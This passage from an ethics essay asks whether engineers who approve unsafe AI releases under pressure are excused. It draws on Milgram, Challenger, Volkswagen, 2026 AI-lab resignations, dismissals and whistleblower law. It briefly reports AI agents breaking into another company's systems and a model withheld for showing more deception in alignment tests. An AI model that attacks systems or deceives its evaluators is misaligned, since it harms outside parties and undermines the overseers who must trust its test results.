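A third explanation is that many subjects did not think they were hurting anyone. Turowetz and Hollander's *Explaining Milgram* supports this with interviews that the experimenter held straight after the sessions. Of the 46 obedient subjects who explained themselves, 33 (72%) said at least once that the learner was not really being harmed, while 59% said they were following instructions and 24% mentioned the importance of the experiment.

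Few of the people Turowetz and Hollander quote claimed to have seen through the deception. The others had assumed that things were normal and that a competent scientist would not let anyone get hurt. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not*, quotes a subject who deferred to the experimenter's judgement, saying, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me".

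Other archival work supports this. Gina Perry and colleagues re-examined Milgram's unpublished data and concluded that subjects were "variously convinced and unconvinced", as quoted in PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*. FAQT's *Was het beroemdste experiment ooit een hoax?* reports that those who believed they were causing pain were more likely to refuse.

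If many subjects doubted the harm, the obedience percentages are a poor guide to what the evaluator, who does think the agent is dangerous, could do. Suppose the 72% figure is accurate and applies to the voice-feedback version. Of every 100 subjects, about 62 obeyed. Roughly 45 of those thought the learner was all right, and about 17 believed they were hurting him. If all 38 who refused also believed they were hurting him, then 17 of the 55 believers obeyed, or about 31%, and most people who thought the harm was real would have refused.

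*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as complying with a demand that one sees as immoral. By that definition, many of Milgram's subjects who are usually called obedient did not obey, because they did not believe they were doing wrong. They may have been careless in trusting the experimenter, but their conduct can't show whether people are able to resist pressure to do what they believe is wrong.

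The obvious weakness of the interviews is that people who have just gone to 450 volts have every reason to say they never believed the shocks were real. The Polish experiment also suggests that doubt explains only some of the obedience. In the debriefing, none of Grzyb and Dolinski's 80 subjects doubted that the shocks were real, yet 67 of them had continued to 150 volts. Some people will knowingly hurt a stranger because a professor asks them to, at least up to the first few cries of pain. Nobody knows how many people without any doubts would continue to the end.

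### How an engineer's position differs

Milgram's subjects also had very little time. They had agreed to an hour, the task turned into something they had not expected, and each shock was only slightly stronger than the last. The evaluator has had weeks with the agent and could have planned what to say. Unless the risk has grown gradually over a series of launches, she also faces one clear decision instead of 30 small ones. If these circumstances gave Milgram's subjects some excuse, most of it does not apply to her.

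The engineer also knows more than Milgram's subjects did. When they worried about the learner, the experimenter could tell them that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage, and most had no way to check. *The Obedience Experiments* quotes one who did, a man Milgram called Jan Rensaleer. He answered, "I know what shocks do to you. I'm an electrical engineer", and refused to go on. A single case proves little, but it shows how expertise can help a person resist reassurance.

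In all but a few versions of Milgram's experiment, subjects had to decide alone. The evaluator can call a colleague on Thursday evening to ask whether 5% seems right, or find out whether anyone else is thinking of refusing. Milgram's subjects were much more likely to refuse after two other teachers did, so looking for a second person who might refuse is one of the most useful things she can do before Friday.

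Distance from the victim makes it harder for the evaluator to refuse. When the learner sat in the same room as the teacher, 16 of 40 subjects obeyed, and when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate, 12 did. The agent's users are much further from the evaluator than a learner behind a wall was from the teacher. She can't hear them, she doesn't know which of them will be hurt, and there is a 95% chance that none of them will be seriously hurt. She may therefore feel very little of the distress that led some of Milgram's subjects to stop, which would help explain why she signed but would not excuse it.

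The largest difference is that an engineer could lose her job for refusing, while nobody in Milgram's laboratory could be dismissed. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) covers Milgram and the threat of dismissal in the same lecture, since both help to explain why mathematicians go along with harmful work. That threat might lead engineers to sign off on systems they judge unsafe even more often than Milgram's subjects obeyed, without impairing their judgement at all. His experiment can't settle whether losing a job is too much to ask of them.

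## What engineers did when told to ship

Engineers who object to a real launch can sometimes lose their careers, a risk nobody in Milgram's laboratory took by walking out. A few of these engineers have left enough evidence to show what they believed, who pressed them, what they did and what happened next.

### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal. The forecast was for a freezing night, and no shuttle had flown with its joints colder than 53°F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended waiting until it was at least that warm.

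NASA's managers objected strongly on the conference call, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves, and a senior manager, Jerald Mason, said they had to make a management decision. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers voted to launch, and nobody asked the engineers to vote. A joint failed the next morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

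The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, attributed the decision to pressure. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

On this account, Lund was in much the same position as the evaluator. He thought the launch was unsafe, nobody threatened to hurt him, and he could have kept to the recommendation he had made an hour earlier. Thiokol might have lost business if he angered NASA, and he might have lost his standing with Mason, but it is fair to ask someone to accept those risks when seven lives are in danger. The pressure therefore does not fully excuse him, though it may lessen his blame.

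Another Thiokol manager, Allan McDonald, did refuse that night. He was the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida and would normally have signed its launch recommendation. He declined, in front of the NASA managers who wanted it. His refusal makes it harder to argue that no one could have resisted the pressure that night, though it doesn't prove that another manager could have.

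McDonald's refusal also illustrates the replacement argument. His superior in Utah, Joseph Kilminster, signed the recommendation and faxed it to Florida, so the launch went ahead. McDonald later told the commission what had happened. Thiokol took away much of his authority, but after members of Congress protested, it put him in charge of redesigning the joint. His refusal saved nobody on Challenger, but by speaking up afterwards he may well have made later flights safer. Someone weighing only the effect on the next morning's launch would have missed that possible benefit.

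### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that the problem was what everyone had gradually come to accept. She rejected the idea that the managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They studied it, calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The invented evaluator who approved a 1% risk, then 2%, then 3.5% followed a similar pattern, but at NASA whole teams did it and wrote down their reasons each time.

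The rules also worked against the engineers on the last night, because NASA expected numbers and Boisjoly couldn't say exactly how cold was too cold. He and his colleagues had put their charts together in a few hours, and the charts showed temperatures only for flights on which the O-rings had been damaged. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included. The commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The hurry seems to have weakened the case for stopping, because the people who were right had too little time to find their best evidence.

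On Vaughan's account, Lund may have voted for a launch he thought acceptable, because NASA's standards had persuaded him that the danger was unproven. His defence would then be ignorance rather than pressure. His own testimony partly supports this. He told the commission that Thiokol usually had to prove it was ready to fly, but this time it had found itself trying to prove that it was not ready, and could not.

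That is a poor excuse for a head of engineering, who should have noticed that the burden of proof had shifted. Mason's remark about the hats gave Lund no new information about O-rings, so if Lund changed his mind because of it, he was not deferring to anyone's better judgement of the danger. Vaughan's explanation is more convincing for the years before 1986, when people approved flight after flight with damaged seals, and for why NASA's managers found the warning so weak. But her explanation can be right even if pressure changed Lund's vote, and it is hard to see what else could have changed it in half an hour.

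### The Volkswagen engineer

According to his plea agreement, James Liang knew that the diesel engine he was helping Volkswagen design could not both meet American emissions limits and attract enough buyers. He and other engineers began designing it for the American market in 2006, and when they realised the problem, they used software to cheat on the official tests. Liang moved to the United States in 2008 to help with the launch, and later helped to hide the software from regulators.

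Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy and cooperated with the investigation. At his sentencing in Detroit in August 2017, his lawyer said Liang was not a greedy man and had acted out of misguided loyalty to his employer, and asked for home detention. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison and a $20,000 fine. Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months and fined him $200,000, saying he hoped the sentence would deter other engineers and executives in the industry.

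Liang's subordinate role did not keep him out of prison, but it may have shortened his sentence. In December the same judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager who had misled regulators, to seven years and a $400,000 fine. Schmidt's prison term was more than twice as long as Liang's, as one would expect if a subordinate is less to blame than a manager. But rank cannot explain the whole difference, because Schmidt pleaded guilty to two charges and Liang to one, and Liang had been helping the prosecutors for months.

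Loyalty is also an odd excuse. Liang's lawyer presumably meant that his client had not cheated for himself, but loyalty explains why Liang put the company ahead of the people who would breathe the fumes, and that was what he did wrong. The same objection applies to an evaluator who signs out of love for her company, though she is less likely to have committed a crime, since signing a form about an uncertain risk is rarely illegal.

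### Rushed tests at OpenAI

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet the May launch date its leaders had set. Some employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. One member of the testing team said the tests had been sufficient but that this was not a good way to do them.

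Nobody in that account is known to have judged GPT-4o unsafe and approved it anyway. A rushed test more often leaves people unsure whether a system is safe, whereas the evaluator had a firm estimate of 5%. Signing while unsure may still be wrong, because the software engineers' code allows approval only on a well-founded belief that the software is safe, and a week of hurried testing may not provide one.

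Days after the launch, Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he was complaining about the company's priorities over several years. Most people who have resigned publicly since then have also objected to a company's general direction.

### Three resignations in 2026

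Mrinank Sharma (not the Sharma who proposed licensing AI engineers) led a safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026. In his farewell letter, he warned that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and Tech Brew (2026) quotes him as describing constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving.

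Of the three men's statements, Sharma's letter comes closest to a first-hand description of situational pressure. But he doesn't say who applied the pressure or whether he ever gave in to it. Someone who finds it hard to live by his values may still manage to, at some sacrifice, and would need an excuse only if he failed.

Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it acquires most of its knowledge. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote that day, in a post quoted by Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. He thought many of OpenAI's staff understood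 the stakes less well than Anthropic's did.

The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* describes the questions Coxon put to the researchers who remained. One was whether they were prepared to start advanced training runs in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, without fully understanding the resulting systems. A researcher who took that question seriously might refuse a particular piece of work, though Coxon does not say that he ever refused one himself.

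His account of leaving also does not fit well with the idea that he faced a single hard choice. He told reporters that incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face, had increased his fears, but that the decision "was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". If his fears grew slowly, he may have spent some months building systems that he already thought reckless to build. Resigning ended his contribution but could not excuse what he had done before then.

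The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and remarks that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed too. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that one wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". This agreement makes it less plausible that Anthropic's researchers carry on because they don't know of the danger. Those who share Coxon's view and stay need some other defence, and most would probably say that staying does more good.

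David Robinson's job at OpenAI was the closest of the three to the evaluator's. He led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he oversaw the reports for 12 launches and helped draft the company's preparedness framework, which sets out how OpenAI decides whether a model is too risky to release. In October he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned. OpenAI was hurrying from one launch to the next, he wrote, and "it is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

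A safety report, like the evaluator's signature, helps a launch proceed because outsiders rely on it. But Robinson's part in releasing 12 systems does not show that he thought them unsafe. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appeared had worked well for chatbots. He thought it had become inadequate because agents now act in the world, and that the care required was far greater than "even a few months ago". He compared the missing safeguards to those at an airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash.

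Robinson considered staying at OpenAI. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* reports that in September, while still there, he posted that the company was changing every day, but added, "I do not know whether we are changing fast enough." He later wrote that he could have stayed and fought for changes in staff and culture. According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he found in practice that he and his colleagues were always absorbed in their immediate work. Deadlines seem to have affected him less by making him approve something than by taking up time he might have used to improve how the company approved things. That weakens the argument for staying to have influence, which also takes time.

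Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him describing his colleagues as people who "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". If he is right, a company can take too little care even when few of its staff knowingly do wrong. That view is closer to Vaughan's account of NASA than to the Rogers Commission's.

### The replies and the doubts

In response to Robinson, OpenAI said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure". According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, the company also said that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. The reply describes policies but does not address whether the staff who write the safety reports have enough time.

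Playtech mentions accusations that some public resignations are part of a coordinated effort to spread distrust of AI and encourage governments to intervene. The people accused deny this, and even a coordinated warning can be accurate. Robinson hired a public relations firm to deal with the attention, though he said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Hiring such a firm is weak evidence of bad faith, since anyone who expects hundreds of calls from journalists might do it.

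Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his job was to explain the models to outsiders. The writer still finds him a fairly reliable narrator, partly because he had not come from the circles where people expect AI to end in catastrophe, but suspects that he absorbed some of OpenAI's assumptions during his three years there. Robinson is probably a good witness to how OpenAI worked and a less authoritative one on the chance of disaster.

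Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips for AI, made a sharper objection to the general call for a slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports him as saying that if the experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". Huang has a large financial interest in continued AI development, but his point deserves an answer from those who agree with Coxon and stay. They may be able to cite the race between companies as an answer, but only if their own work makes the outcome better.

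### Who refused a particular release

Sharma, Coxon and Robinson all left jobs, but none of them says they refused a manager's request to approve a system. This matters because engineers can object to their company's whole direction without ever having to decide whether to approve a system, while engineers who admire their company may soon face that decision.

Some people have left over a single decision. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew reports that she feared the incentives the advertisements would create more than she trusted the company's current promises about them. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware team, left amid its deal with the Pentagon, which chief executive Sam Altman admitted "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Gizmodo. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety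 brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that when other employees raised concerns about the military work, Altman told them that they did not get to weigh in on how the government used force. Neither Hitzig's nor Kalinowski's approval is known to have been required for these decisions.

There seems to be no well-known case of a named person at an AI company withholding a required approval because they thought a system was unsafe, as Allan McDonald did before the Challenger launch. Daniel Kokotajlo did refuse to sign a document when he left OpenAI, but it was a promise not to criticise the company.

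In 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive defence contracts, Bloomberg reported. They objected to the customers rather than to a danger in the software, but the case is still fairly close to refusing to ship an unsafe system. The engineers turned down one identified task, kept their jobs at the time, and got Google to postpone the feature. They were also hard to replace and refused as a group.

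Refusals of a particular release may be rare because few AI workers' signatures affect whether a system ships. Engineers may also leave before anyone asks them to sign, or companies may settle disagreements in private. Perhaps most people who are asked to sign do so. The public record is not enough to tell which of these explanations are correct.

The resignations over safety show that money and the company's expectations don't make everyone unable to refuse, though people who give up a well-paid job may be unusually brave or unusually well off. Public statements are weaker evidence. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving. He may well mean it, but no one had offered him that trade.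 The evaluator's choice is also harder to recognise, because it involves a smaller danger, an ordinary form and a manager who is waiting.

### Acting together

The open letter that Samuel Marks and other AI company employees signed in July 2026 was called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, as Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* reports. The letter of three former safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that 394 of the signatures came from OpenAI. (OpenAI had dismissed all three, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the two sides disagree about why.)

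Signing the letter took much less courage than refusing a release. Amodei and two of OpenAI's founders signed it, so few employees can have expected it to anger their superiors. The letter was a request to governments and did not commit anyone to decline any work, so an evaluator could have signed it in July and approved the agent on Friday without contradicting it.

It may still have made later refusals easier. People often keep a doubt to themselves because they think no one else shares it, and an OpenAI engineer can see from the 394 names that others share hers. After Coxon resigned, employees at several companies urged senior executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards, according to The Irish Times. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. There were reasons to doubt that this would happen soon, because both companies were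 planning to sell shares to the public and people there worried that an agreement to slow down might break competition law.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal project, focuses more directly on what happens inside a company. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments." Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September. She acknowledged that people might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to ask how to use their leverage.

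For the evaluator, a promise between colleagues would be more useful than another public letter. Milgram's subjects usually stopped after seeing two other people refuse. Suppose her company has four signers, and each would refuse an unsafe release only if at least one other did. All four may sign because each is waiting for somebody else to refuse. If two of them agree beforehand that neither will sign above a 1% risk, a release above that limit loses both their signatures, and the other two no longer have to be the first to refuse. It is too early to say whether the Coalition has led to any such agreement. But once such a group exists, an engineer who expects pressure and never contacts it has a little less excuse for saying that she faced her manager alone.

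### When test results stop a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reportedly said the model had done badly on alignment tests and shown higher levels of deception. OpenAI released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

This cancellation is good evidence that an evaluator's findings can stop a launch. Someone ran those tests and reported the results honestly. If they had softened the results, the people deciding on the release would have lost their reason to cancel it. An evaluator who believes the company will ship no matter what she writes has to explain why her case is different.

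She can't judge from one cancellation how likely she is to succeed. Robinson alone worked on the reports for 12 launches, but those models may have passed their tests fairly, so the launches shouldn't be counted as 12 failures to stop a dangerous model. The circumstances of the cancellation were also unusual. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer and the whole industry was under scrutiny, so releasing a deceptive model would have been especially embarrassing. Having another model ready for the following day presumably made it easier to hold this one back.

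The public account does not describe anyone refusing. The company seems to have acted on bad results without resisting, as a well-run company should. If that became normal, evaluators would rarely need to be brave. They would be tempted earlier, when deciding whether to include a worrying result in the report, and pressure at that stage is much harder for outsiders to see.

### Engineers who left no record

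Surveys and interviews include people whom newspapers don't cover. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who build software and interviewed 21, across five continents. They let the engineers name their own ethical concerns instead of asking about a fixed list. Those concerns included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising, and ranged in scope from a simple bug to whether an entire industry should exist.

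Many of these engineers had recognised a problem but couldn't get it resolved. Personal insecurity, such as over money or immigration status, held some of them back, as did their organisations' incentives. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need more collective power, because teaching them to spot ethical problems does little if they can't act on them. This fits the earlier survey, in which most IT professionals said they would object to a decision and then carry it out.

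"Lacked power" can mean that an engineer couldn't change the product or that she couldn't stop working on it, and only the second meaning helps the evaluator. An engineer who asks her company to drop a product and fails may still have been able to stop working on it. The study's sample is also biased, because people who volunteer to talk about ethical concerns probably have more of them than their colleagues.

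The public cases are far more biased. Suppose that, over several years, 1,000 engineers are told to ship something they judge unsafe. Of these, 700 ship it without objecting, 200 object and then ship it, 90 quietly decline, and 10 resign in public. Although 90% shipped, a newspaper reader would learn about only the 10 who resigned, and might conclude that engineers with serious doubts leave. The reader would have seen the same 10 resignations if 300 had shipped and 690 had quietly declined. The public record therefore can't show whether engineers usually ship or refuse.

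Quiet refusals, like quiet approvals, go unrecorded because no accident draws attention to them. If an evaluator tells her manager that she can't sign off and he delays the launch by two weeks, nobody writes an article about it.

The older cases became public because something went wrong. Investigators questioned Lund because Challenger exploded. Earlier, other managers had approved flights with damaged O-rings, and the crews returned safely. No commission asked those managers what they had believed, but some may have had doubts as strong as Lund's. If so, they were as much to blame as he was for overriding their doubts.

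## What refusal costs and what the law protects

An engineer who refuses to approve a release risks her job, her shares and perhaps her chances of another job. These losses don't count as duress in law, but a moral excuse depends partly on whether it is fair to ask her to bear them. The evaluator's one in five chance of losing $100,000 was invented. People at real AI companies have risked much more, though by speaking out or, according to their employer, by mishandling information. None of them is known to have lost a job for refusing to approve a release.

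### Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign exit papers promising never to criticise it. He refused, even though he stood to lose shares that had already vested. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of those shares at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo said they made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

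The terms became public that May, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for them. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so. It took the promise out of its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. So Kokotajlo did not have to give up the money he had risked.

His refusal shows that at least one person could turn down a fortune under pressure, but not that everyone in his position had a duty to. If he had signed to protect most of his family's savings, few people would have blamed him much, since other critics of OpenAI remained free to speak. Avoiding the same loss would be a weaker excuse for approving an agent that might kill ten people.

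The case also matters to anyone who plans to sign now and object once her shares vest, because under OpenAI's old terms Kokotajlo could have lost shares that had already vested.

### Dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, TechSpot reports. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination, not for any concern she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is hard to prove a dismissal like this was retaliation. An innocent company would find it almost as hard to prove that it wasn't, because the evidence concerns a private complaint.

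In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said in a statement reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what the three had described in their open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

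The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. METR is the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. He believes he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking anything. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

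In OpenAI's favour, it could have acted sooner if it wanted to punish criticism. All three researchers had been posting regularly about AI safety, and Korbak had openly criticised the company about three weeks before it dismissed him. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a September post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no more specific account of what they had done, so outsiders can't check its explanation. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and is hardly neutral, objects that the company dismissed them two days after its president signed an accord promising to work with outside evaluators. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers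 Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not connect the dismissals to the METR work. The three may also have broken a real rule, and OpenAI might have forgiven someone less troublesome.

An evaluator elsewhere in the company would not know which account to believe, and her excuse depends on what she could reasonably expect to happen to her. If she reasonably feared the same treatment, that fear counts in her favour even if OpenAI's account is true. But she can infer more from these dismissals about the risk of talking to outsiders than about the risk of refusing to sign a form. If she refuses and shares nothing outside the company, her manager could still dismiss her, but would need a different reason.

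### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, some researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain discovered that their contracts banned them from criticising the company for life. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who had both resigned over Google's military work, revealed the clause on the same day. Liguori described it to the BBC, and Kirsch published the version he had signed in 2024. Kirsch said that it made no exception for whistleblowing and that he had formally complained about it in September, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports.

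On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the contract clause restricting criticism by former employees. On 3 November a spokesperson said that new employees' contracts no longer had this restriction. Existing contracts still had the clause, and NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff wanted it removed. That seems reasonable, since a later executive could take back an informal promise more easily than a signed amendment.

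Much of the clause may have been unenforceable anyway. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure", which includes information about crimes, legal breaches and dangers to health and safety. This would probably protect a researcher who reports that an agent is likely to injure people. But the clause may still bind one who says only that Google should not work with armies, because that is an opinion about lawful business.

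An unenforceable clause can still frighten people, and one employee told The Washington Post that intimidation must be its purpose. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may reasonably keep quiet rather than test the clause in court. This partly excuses failing to warn the public, but it does not excuse signing a release form, because refusing to sign does not criticise anybody.

### Laws that protect reporting

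In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for them, because those laws mostly protected people who reported illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not illegal. California's SB 53 partly addresses this complaint. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

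The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It forbids them to retaliate against an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which describes the evaluator well if she works for such a company. She may report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. The danger must be catastrophic, meaning a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, and it must arise in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

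A 5% chance of ten deaths is therefore not enough. But an employee may also report a violation of SB 53 itself, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If the framework required an evaluator's approval before any model was released, and executives released one without that approval, she could report that even if she was unsure how many people were in danger.

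The rules of proof help employees. Suppose a company dismisses an evaluator a month after she makes a protected report. She only needs to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If a court thought there was a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway, she should win. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues and make the company pay her lawyers.

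Korbak's talks with METR would probably not count as protected reports under these provisions, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. His warnings to his superiors might count if he had reasonable cause to think they showed a catastrophic danger.

SB 53 does not protect contractors. A California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the bill's amendments, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late changes for narrowing who qualifies.

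The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and contractors. It would protect reports of any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, so the evaluator could report a risk of ten deaths. If her employer retaliated, she could get her job back with double her lost pay, and no contract could force her into private arbitration first.

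The bill is not yet law. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and another sponsor had also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that lawmakers were still trying to add provisions to the defence bill at the start of December. If neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment passes before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation.

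A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extends that protection to those who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and shareholders. If an employer punishes someone after she reports, it has to prove that it had a good reason.

All these rules, including section 43J and the EU directive, concern giving information. Neither SB 53's whistleblower provisions nor the federal bill mentions refusing to do a task. The law most clearly protects engineers who object or disclose, and it often doesn't cover the step between the two, declining to sign.

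The gap may be smaller in practice. If the evaluator emails her manager that she won't sign because the agent could kill people, her refusal is also a report of a danger. Under the federal bill, a company that dismissed her would have to show convincingly that it did so because she didn't sign the form, not because she sent the email. An evaluator who refuses without explanation could not argue that she was dismissed for reporting a danger, so she has a practical reason as well as a moral one to write down why she is refusing.

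### Laws that protect refusing

Some workers in other industries do have a right to refuse. In 1974 two maintenance men at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor, because a colleague had fallen through it to his death 12 days earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld the federal rule that protected them. The rule lets a worker refuse a task if she reasonably believes it could kill or seriously injure her and there is no time to call in an inspector. Where possible, she must first ask her employer to remove the danger.

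That rule protects people from their own working conditions, and the evaluator is in no danger at her desk. The Federal Railroad Safety Act is much closer to her case. Under the Act, a railway may not punish someone responsible for inspecting track or equipment who refuses to authorise its use because she believes it is hazardous. This protection applies even if only passengers are at risk. The inspector must act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in her place would also have to see an imminent danger of death or serious injury that leaves no time for another remedy. Where possible, the inspector must tell the railway that she will not authorise use until the fault is fixed.

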